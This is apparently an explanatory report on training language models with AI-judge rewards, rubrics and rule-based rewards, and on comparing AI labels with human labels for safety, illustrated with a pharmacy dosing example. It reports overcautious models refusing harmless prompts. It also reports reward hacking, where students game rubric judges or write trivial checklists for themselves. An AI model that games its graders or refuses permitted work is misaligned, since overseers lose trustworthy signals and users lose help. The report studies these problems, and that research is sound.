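The clip holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the student gains nothing by pushing a token's probability past that range in the rewarded direction. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in the limit, the method does as well as one that knows the student's true expected reward at every step.

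Suppose the user with kidney disease asks how many ibuprofen tablets to take, and the pharmacy's student writes four replies. The checklist has two essential criteria (warn about the kidneys, refer to a pharmacist or doctor), one pitfall (don't name a number of tablets) and one optional criterion (use plain wording). The weights add up to 3.2, and all four replies are plainly worded.

| Reply | Criteria missed | Score | Standardized score |
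|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, refers, names no number | None | 1.00 | +1.14 |
| Refers, names no number | Warning | 0.69 | +0.19 |
| Warns, says "two tablets", refers | No number | 0.72 | +0.28 |
| Says "two tablets" and nothing more | Warning, referral, no number | 0.09 | −1.61 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The third reply works out a dose for a particular user, which the pharmacy's longer rule forbids, but it scores above average, so training makes the words "two tablets" more likely. It also scores higher than the second reply, which breaks no rule. In this group, the pitfall would need a weight above 1.5 to push the third reply below average, and in a group of worse replies even that might not be enough. It's safer to make the criterion a veto, so any reply naming a number scores zero. The standardized scores then become +1.33, +0.61, −0.97 and −0.97.

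Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together, which Lambert describes as a bias of the method. If three replies score 0.90 and the fourth 0.91, the fourth gets +1.73, more than the perfect reply got above. With an unreliable judge, that 0.01 difference may be noise. But a judge that scores every reply too high by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess.

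### Rule-Based Rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI was already using yes/no questions for safety training in 2024. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) argues that principles such as choosing the less harmful response left too much to the judge's discretion. Human labels had also caused problems. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

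The researchers divided requests by the response they wanted, which could be to comply, to refuse briefly or to decline with empathy. They then wrote propositions, which are yes/no statements about a reply, for example that it contains an apology or judges the user. A grader model reads the reply with a few worked examples, and the probability that it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. Further features combine these probabilities into the chance that the reply belongs to a class such as "ideal". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of request. The total reward adds them to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

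$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

To fit the weights, the team had a model write four replies to each prompt. For a request that calls for refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content, so the correct ranking followed from the instructions. For each pair in which reply $a$ should beat reply $b$, fitting reduces

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1+R_{\text{tot}}(b)-R_{\text{tot}}(a)\bigr)$$

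which reaches zero once $a$ leads by a point. With so few weights, a laptop can do this in a couple of minutes. The researchers also labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to improve the grader's prompts. On these replies, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, which is worse than guessing.

The main result is an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of how often the student avoided unsafe content and how often it avoided refusing a harmless prompt. Researchers on the team graded the replies without knowing which model had written them.

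| Training data or reward | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with human safety labels was the safest of the three, but it scored 91.7 against 97.1 for Rule-Based Rewards because it refused about 15% of harmless prompts. It also scored below a model with no safety training. The labels were part of the problem. A first model trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, because only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a refusal marked as bad. The team repaired the data by hand before making the comparison. Rule-Based Rewards don't depend on such examples, since a needless refusal loses points whenever the student produces one.

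The benefit over helpfulness training is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real chats. There the helpful model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards 96%, and the one trained with human labels 99.8%. These scores are based on the same propositions that supplied the reward, but two other classifiers ranked the models in the same order. F1 counts both kinds of error equally, but a pharmacy that considers a dangerous dose much worse than a needless referral might reasonably choose the model trained with human labels.

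When Mu and colleagues tried smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but needless refusals increased. The pharmacy could miss the increase if it tested its assistant only on dangerous questions.

### A checklist for every prompt

Mu and colleagues expected their method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where explicit rules are difficult to state. Rubric rewards address part of this problem by giving each prompt its own checklist. Gunjal and colleagues had a model use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student using these criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the student on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

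The best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a student trained on plain scores from 1 to 10.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written checklist, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written checklist, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |

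Adding a reference answer to plain scoring helped about as much as adding a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest checklist method significantly beats scoring with a reference answer, but its lead in this experiment was only 0.3 points. Using both a reference answer and a checklist gave the best results. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main tests, so the student may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

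In the best-performing version, the judge read the checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, although they make it easier to see why an answer lost points. Using the same checklist for every prompt did worse because it missed what each question required.

A fixed checklist can also become outdated as the student changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers during training to find criteria the list lacks, which raised results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written lists alone. The student can also write its own checklist, but it could then choose criteria that are trivial to meet. To prevent this, *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) adds a second reward for meeting a reference checklist that the student didn't write.

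Wording can also cause grading errors. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies sensitivity to the prompt as a common cause of unstable rubric scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that gave full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The pharmacy should therefore split "warns about the kidneys and refers to a pharmacist" into two questions.

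### Criteria from a crowd

Usually, people say which answer is better and a model infers the reasons. OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked people for the reasons as well. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contested prompts, such as whether universal basic income would help the US economy. They also rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After language models removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

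The full version of CoVal weights each criterion by

$$w=\bar{s}\,n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average rating and $n$ is the number of people who gave one. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable sum. The fourth root gives a lone participant a lot of influence. Only its author rated an added criterion, and one that its author rated 10 counts as much as one that sixteen people rated 5 on average. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and counts them equally.

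To test the scores, 982 people, some of them new to the project, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the short version 76%, so the many extra criteria brought no measurable improvement.

The long lists would also be risky as a reward because some of their criteria conflict. On one prompt about polygyny in Senegal, participants wanted both no religious commentary and some Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also note that a full score would require an overly long answer. They offer CoVal mainly for studying disagreements and diagnosing models, and they didn't train a student on it. The approach could help the pharmacy decide how much warning customers want with a printed dose, but the safe dose for someone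 with kidney disease is a question for pharmacists.

### Students that judge themselves

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, had a single model write answers and grade them. They started with Llama 2 70B, 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judgements, but the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The model being trained then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair.

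The next version of the student trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In RLHF's objective, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best possible student satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and leaves an expression in terms of the student's probabilities. DPO trains the student so that this expression fits the labelled choices.

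With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the second version beat the first in 56% of comparisons and lost in 12%. A third version improved again, though not on mathematics or logic. But only the starting data included human rankings. After that, nothing outside the model corrected its scores, and errors can build up over repeated rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements. This trains the model to judge as well as to answer, but both grades still come from the same model.

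*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, gets its correct verdicts from the way the answers are made. A model answered a question, then slightly changed the question and answered that. The second answer should be good in itself but wrong for the original question. In the pharmacy example, the model might drop the kidney disease from the question and write a sensible reply for a healthy adult. That reply would be dangerous for the user who asked. The model being trained as a judge then compared each pair of answers up to 15 times. The researchers kept one judgement that preferred the first answer, or dropped the pair if there was none, and trained the next version of the judge on the judgements they kept.

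After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose from 75.4 to 88.3, compared with 85.6 from training on 10,000 human-labelled examples. On another test, agreement with human judgements rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The method teaches a judge to notice when an answer doesn't fit the question, which is only part of what people care about.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, draws on more outside evidence. Kimi's announcement says the model acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report. *Kimi K2*, a blog summary, says the critic first trains on preference data and then ranks pairs of answers against several checklists, some of them written by people. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps learning from results on tasks with checkable answers. This helps keep it accurate in mathematics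 and code, but it helps the pharmacy only if what the critic learns there carries over to questions about medicines. All these designs also leave room for self-preference, since the judge is grading its own writing.

### Answer order and length

A judge may choose a different winner when the same two answers swap places. Wang and colleagues tested their judge in both orders on pairs with human ratings. After five rounds of training, it was right 71.6% of the time in one order and 70.3% in the other, but it was right in both orders only 60.6% of the time. This means it was right in just one order for about a fifth of the pairs. The original model was right in just one order for about 18% of pairs, so training made the judge more accurate without making it less sensitive to order.

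The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of judge calls. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate their models, they counted a disagreement between the two runs as a tie. A developer who has the judge's probabilities can average the log-odds from the two runs instead. If the log-odds in favour of A are $s+b$ when A comes first and $s-b$ when it comes second, the position effect $b$ cancels and the average is $s$.

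An AI judge can favor a longer answer even when it doesn't follow the user's instructions. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark," and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge favored the second as more comprehensive, although it named three species. A judge trained on labelled preferences identified the error and chose the first.

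Checklists can also encourage length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, but they don't always. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written checklists raised the average score on held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter. The improvement in score is probably slightly overstated, because the developers had used the same prompts to pick the best version of the student. The pharmacy could add a criterion that a reply to a simple question contains no unnecessary warnings, which would also discourage the habit of sending everyone to a doctor.

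### More lenient verdicts in long rulesets

Giving a judge the whole ruleset at once takes fewer calls than asking about each rule separately, but it makes the judge more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton, November 2026) showed this by testing six judges on 500 scenarios with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification.

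In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who needs help sleeping. The AI answers that melatonin is generally considered safe and that it would probably try it for a few weeks, but doesn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together. The project page by Liao and colleagues has another case, in which an AI tells a slightly drunk user to take over the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged this a violation of the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it saw that rule alone, but not when it saw the full set.

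Write 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. If breaking one rule breaks the ruleset $C$, a consistent judge should satisfy

$$Y_C=\max_{c\in C} Y_c$$

where $Y_C$ is its verdict on the whole set and each $Y_c$ is its verdict on one rule in a separate call. With two rules, the judges broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios, and with all 57 in 40% to 80%. The cause wasn't careless adding up. When a judge had to list a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict, the two almost always agreed. It had judged the individual rules more leniently.

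However, leniency isn't always a mistake. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as being creative, which other rules may rightly override. The equation also counts a false alarm on any single rule against the overall verdict. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies on each rule, independently, would flag 44% of harmless replies across 57 rules. Some of the growth with ruleset size may come from the separate calls being too strict. That explanation is less comforting for safety rules, such as one against pursuing goals the model wasn't given. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of that rule when it appeared in the full set.

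Telling the judge to go through every rule in order reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its overall verdict matched its verdicts on separate rules, which cut its inconsistency rate from 0.709 to 0.375. Rewriting the rules also helped. An automated process produced two new versions of the ruleset, both of which stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. They made 18% and 21% of scenarios newly consistent and 4% newly inconsistent.

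Clearer rules may also help in a more basic way, by making judge models more likely to agree with one another. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* reports that, for 20 of 56 rules adapted from a Claude constitution, judge models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

Liao and colleagues didn't test how an inconsistent judge affects a student in training. GRPO would cancel out leniency that raised every reply's score equally, but a judge that overlooks a broken rule raises the scores of only the replies that break it. The pharmacy should therefore check its dosing rule in a separate call, even if it grades tone and clarity together.

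## Estimating what is saved and lost against human labels

Once the pharmacy has a rule and a checklist, it could give them to a panel of pharmacists instead of a judge model. Developers who choose the model hope to save money and time, get more consistent labels, relabel easily when the rules change, and spare people from reading harmful text. These benefits matter little if AI labels produce a worse student model.

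### AI and human feedback at Google

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Google's PaLM 2 XS, once on human preference labels and once on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, both reward models learned from the same pairs of answers.

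People then judged the trained students on about 2,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt. They ranked the answers in the summary and helpfulness tests, and marked each answer in the harmlessness test as harmless or harmful.

| Result | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
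| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

On summaries and helpfulness, the differences between human and AI feedback are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, the student trained on AI feedback won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness.

Both trained students wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and length can sway raters. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 61% for human feedback and 59% for AI feedback. So length explains about half of the apparent improvement over the starting model, but it doesn't favour either kind of feedback. On harmlessness, the same correction slightly raised the scores, to 78% for human feedback and 91% for AI feedback.

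The harmlessness result is the most favourable to AI labels, but the raters didn't judge whether the harmless answers were also useful, so an empty refusal could count as a success. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, describes later work in which basic RLAIF made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. The researchers suggested mixing human and AI feedback.

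Lee and colleagues tried one such mixture on summaries, training a reward model on both human and AI labels, and found no benefit. The resulting student beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone. The difference isn't significant, and raters liked the two students equally. This was a single experiment, and the researchers suggest other designs that might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human preferences on the improved student's answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

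Another experiment tested a form of self-grading for helpfulness. The judge was the same checkpoint (saved version) that the student started from, and it scored each answer directly during training. Raters preferred the trained student to the starting model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by training on its own grades, at least on helpfulness and at first. The experiment didn't test self-grading for safety.

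### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, using prices from 2023. Their prompt for comparing two summaries averaged 830 tokens, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. They ran each comparison in both orders, so at GPT-4's prices a label cost

$$2\times\left(830\times\frac{\$0.03}{1{,}000}+61\times\frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000}\right)\approx\$0.06$$

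The estimate for human labelling uses the price of Google Cloud's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A Reddit post and two summaries total 304 words, so labelling them costs about $0.67.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. It also uses GPT-4's price of $0.06 per label, although the labels that matched human feedback in the experiments came from PaLM 2.

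Prices have since moved further apart. OpenAI's 2026 price list gives the following costs for the same number of tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 2.3 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0.45 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.02 cents |

The cheapest models are falling in price especially fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs half that. Human labels haven't had a similar drop in price. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

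An AI label costs more when the judge reasons at length, because it generates far more than 61 tokens. If Astra generated 2,000 tokens in each of the two calls, a label would cost about 22 cents, more than a GPT-4 label cost in 2023. A cheap judge may also be too inaccurate to use, which would require a more expensive one. In Google's experiments, PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs and PaLM 2 XS on only 63%.

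Human labels also cost more when the question is hard enough to need several annotators. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, paid its annotators $12 an hour and had ten of them check each item in a sample. Assuming each check took a minute, one opinion would cost 20 cents and ten would cost $2.

### Time, new rules and harmful text

Human labels take weeks to arrive. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000. Batches arrive weekly, and buyers usually throw out more of the early ones because the vendor is still learning what they want. In busy fields such as mathematics and coding, buyers must book labellers weeks ahead. An AI judge can start the day its prompt is ready, though someone still has to test the prompt.

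Developers face the delay and the cost again whenever they change the rules. Anthropic used 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness in the original Constitutional AI work. At the prices from Lee and colleagues, relabelling them would cost about $11,000 with AI and $122,000 with people. With GPT-6 Sol, it would cost about $830. These figures are calculated estimates rather than measured savings, and they assume that each comparison is as long as a pair of Reddit summaries. A developer using human labels might keep a bad rule because it has already paid for the data.

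Using a judge also meant that people didn't have to read those 182,831 pairs of answers to harmful prompts. The gain is partial, because people still wrote some of the prompts and compared the finished models. A developer who checks the judge on the worst material still needs someone to read it. None of these experiments measured how much distress the labellers avoided.

### Agreement on safety labels

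An AI judge applies one reading of the rule to every answer, while contractors may apply several. That makes the judge's labels more uniform, but they are useful only if its reading is close to what people mean. Several projects in 2026 compared AI and human labels on safety questions, but they didn't compare student models trained on those labels, so they don't replace Google's experiment.

AI judges and humans agree often when the questions are fairly clear. *MME-Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of human annotators (35 in total). The model matched the vote on about 94% of harm-severity labels and 92% of labels describing the answers. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another, although the sample had only 80 items.

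AI and human labels agree less often on finer distinctions. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, used GPT-4o to label outputs as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. On a sample of 3,000, its kappa with human labels was 0.64, and many of the disagreements were borderline cases. *BabelSafe* includes some answers deliberately written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe, and individual annotators matched the AI-generated labels on only 72.6% of them.

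People also disagree with one another on such questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when a user disputes their answer. On whether the model held to its original claim, the kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. On whether the answer contained an explicit apology, the kappa between the two people was 0.91. The pharmacy should similarly expect pharmacists to agree nearly always on whether a reply names a number of tablets, but less often on whether it gives enough warning.

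In mental health, even experts' labels can be very unreliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 on one factor, boundaries. This means that roughly 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers, and the rest from differences between raters and from noise. Answers about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement. An AI judge would label the answers more consistently, but its labels wouldn't necessarily be correct.

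Lee and colleagues note that their judge's 78% agreement with human preferences on summaries compares well with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. But they tested the judge only on pairs where a person had expressed a strong preference. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison favors the judge.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

A simple budget puts numbers on Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Suppose the pharmacy has $670 to find out how often its assistant handles borderline questions correctly, and the true rate is near 50%. At Lee and colleagues' prices, that buys 1,000 human labels or about 11,170 AI labels. If the true rate is $p$, the number of labels is $n$ and the labeller's answers are off by a constant $b$ on average, the typical error of the estimate is

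$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+b^2}$$

For this example, we assume that the human labels have no shared bias and that the judge passes 5 percentage points too many replies.

| Labels for $670 | Standard error | Assumed bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels | 1.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points |
| 11,170 AI labels | 0.5 points | 5 points | 5.0 points |

Even a million AI labels would leave an error of 5.0 points, and the pharmacy could get the same accuracy from 100 human labels for $67. The AI labels would be the better buy here only if the judge's bias were below about 1.5 points. This comparison generously assumes that the human panel has no shared bias. If the panel shared a bias of 2 points, its total error would be 2.5 points.

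Bias also matters in training, even though training doesn't require an accurate average. If contractors choose the wrong reply at random a quarter of the time, a reward model with enough data still learns that the right reply wins 75% of comparisons, which puts it 1.1 points ahead under the Bradley–Terry model. A judge's consistent mistakes don't cancel out with more data.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't fix this either. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each comparison and averaged the results. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

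### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A small human sample can do more than sit alongside the AI labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use it to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and both the judge and people label a small set. If $L$ is the training loss under each kind of label, the corrected loss is

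$$L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}}-\bigl(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small}}-L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\bigr)$$

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. The full method also gives different weights to the pairs in the small set, because the answers in the two sets may come from different models.

In one test, the researchers adjusted a judge to favour longer summaries and supplied labels they treated as reliable for 20% of the data. These labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, not people, and the same model compared the students' summaries with the reference summaries. A student trained on a plain mixture of both kinds of label wrote summaries that beat the references 71.8% of the time. The correction raised this to 74.6%, and using the reliable labels throughout gave 81.6%, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. With GPT-6 Luna as the evaluator,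 the correction's gain was 2.2 points.

The same idea works for the pharmacy's estimate, but it doesn't save money at 2023 prices. Suppose the pharmacy splits the $670 equally between human and AI labels. If the judge and the panel disagree on 10% of individual replies, the corrected estimate has an error of about 1.6 points, the same as if the pharmacy had spent everything on human labels. If they disagree on 20%, the error is 2.1 points. The correction removes the bias, but it is noisy because the human sample is small, so for a single rate the pharmacy might as well use only human labels.

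### Starting from 9,000 labels

Training needs far more labels than an estimate does, but people don't have to supply most of them. In the Meta paper *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) started with the pretrained model Llama 3 8B and what they count as 9,000 human-labelled examples. Of these, 5,000 were prompts with good answers from an open dataset. The other 4,000 were human scores from 0 to 10, which they used to train the same model as a judge.

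The model then wrote 100 million prompts. In each of ten rounds, the researchers took 50,000 new prompts, sampled 200 answers to each and had the judge pick the best. They then retrained the original model on the starting examples and all the winning answers so far. In total, the judge scored about 100 million answers, which would have cost $67 million at $0.67 each.

The final student came very close to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained with millions of human annotations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the student won 22.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the Instruct model won 22.9%. Most of the student's improvement came from training on the 5,000 examples rather than from the AI labels. That training raised the average score GPT-4o gave the model across five benchmarks from 4.00 to 7.94. Ten rounds with the judge then raised it to 8.22, compared with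 8.25 for the Instruct model.

Training on just 4,000 human scores also raised the share of RewardBench's safety comparisons in which the judge picked the better answer, from 63% to 72%. This rose to 87% when the researchers replaced the whole-number score the judge wrote with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. With both changes, however, the judge was right in only 54% of the hard chat comparisons, barely better than guessing.

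ALMA's results cover helpfulness and accuracy, and Yasunaga and colleagues leave safety for future work. They found that the generated prompts included too many common requests and too few specialised ones, such as medical questions with detailed symptoms and lab results. Rebalancing the prompts by topic helped a little. A pharmacy that relied on generated prompts would need to check that they included enough questions about kidney disease, pregnancy and drug interactions.

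Using few human labels can still be expensive. The whole process took about five days on 512 H100 graphics chips, which would cost roughly $123,000 at an assumed $2 per chip per hour.

### Which labels to buy from a model

AI labels are a better choice than human labels when a project needs tens of thousands of them, the question has an explicit answer, and people would mostly agree on it. Several questions on the pharmacy's checklist are like this, such as whether a reply names a number of tablets or mentions a pharmacist. A mistake on one reply does little damage, and if the pharmacy rewrites the rule, it can run the judge again overnight.

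Human labels are worth paying for when the label has to establish what is true or what people want. Lee and colleagues say that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, labels from trained experts who follow strict policies should be the gold standard. AI labels are poor evidence of public opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that preferences learned from them come from whatever model or principles produced the labels, rather than from a sample of people. If the pharmacy wants to know how much warning its customers find helpful, it has to ask them.

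When experts disagree as much as they did on mental health, buying more labels from either source is a waste. The pharmacists should first discuss the difficult cases and write down their decisions, which the judge or a new panel can then apply.

For everything in between, a developer can have the judge label first and send people only the doubtful cases. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to find them. A model labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The pattern of the reward model's scores then shows which labels are probably wrong, and people correct those. The goal is to match the quality of a fully human-labelled dataset with less than half of the human work. The method could still miss a mistake that the judge makes consistently, because the reward model may learn it too. The pharmacy should therefore also have people label some random pairs.

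Under such a plan, the pharmacy could have GPT-6 Sol label 20,000 pairs of replies for about $90, if the replies were as short as Google's summaries. A pharmacist who earns an assumed $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each pair would cost $2 a label, or $1,000 for 500 pairs. Most of the money should still go to the pharmacist, because without those 500 labels the pharmacy couldn't tell whether the AI's 20,000 are any good.

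## Checking the judge against human labels before training

To find out which mistakes a judge makes, developers compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample kept out of training, called the human check set.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should come from the outputs the judge will grade. For the pharmacy, those are its own student's replies to its own prompts, including the dull ones. A good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well the judge will grade these replies. Suppose the student writes 20,000 replies, and the judge flags each one it classifies as breaking the dosing rule. Three pharmacists then label 500 of the replies without seeing one another's labels or the judge's.

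It is easy to forget to hide the judge's verdict from the human labellers, and seeing it pulls their labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether AI recommenders suggest titles that aren't in the catalogue, and it acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

The next step is to measure how closely the pharmacists agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. If their agreement is poor, they should rewrite the rule before concluding that the judge is wrong. If they disagree on only a few replies, they can settle those labels by a procedure chosen in advance, such as discussion or a majority vote.

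Random sampling finds few bad replies when most are good. If about 9% of replies break the rule, 500 random ones will include about 47 that do. The pharmacy could find more by labelling 250 replies that the judge flagged and 250 that it passed, but it has to weight each group by its share of all replies. Say the judge flagged 12% of all replies, and the pharmacists find 156 bad ones in the flagged group and 5 in the passed group. Without weighting, the judge appears to have caught 156 out of 161, or 97%. But the passed group represents 88% of all replies, so each miss in it counts for far more. After weighting, the judge caught only about 80%.

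### Two error rates

That 80% is the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. The pharmacy needs to measure both, because a useless judge can have high overall accuracy. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a judge that passes every reply is 95% accurate but flags none of the unsafe ones.

Two judges with the same accuracy can also err in opposite directions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND for stress-testing judges. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 edited transcripts of AI agents correctly. Opus missed 5 of the 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm, while Gemini missed 2 violations and raised 4 false alarms.

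Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on how the judge is used. If it filters training data, a miss lets a dangerous reply into the student model's training set, while a false alarm usually just discards a good one. False alarms become harmful when they all fall on one kind of reply, such as those stating the printed maximum dose of paracetamol, and this can happen even when the judge's specificity is 0.95.

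### Correcting the flagged rate

Once the pharmacy knows both error rates, it can work out how many replies are really unsafe. The judge flags some unsafe replies correctly and some safe ones by mistake, so

$$\text{flagged rate}=\text{true rate}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true rate})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

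Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for AI judges in the same way.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of replies as unsafe, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. The 12% figure is too high because false alarms outnumber misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge overstates the rate when fewer than 20% of replies are unsafe and understates it when more are.

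If the sensitivity is really 0.50, the same 12% means that 15.6% of replies are unsafe. Sensitivity can fall even if the judge stays the same. For example, a judge might catch 90% of blatant violations, such as "take three tablets", and 30% of subtle ones, such as a dosing timetable presented as general information. If five in six violations are blatant, its sensitivity is 0.80. If training removes most of the blatant ones, so that only one in three of the remaining violations is blatant, its sensitivity falls to 0.50. A pharmacy that kept using the old sensitivity would then report that 9.3% of replies are unsafe, when the true figure is 15.6%.

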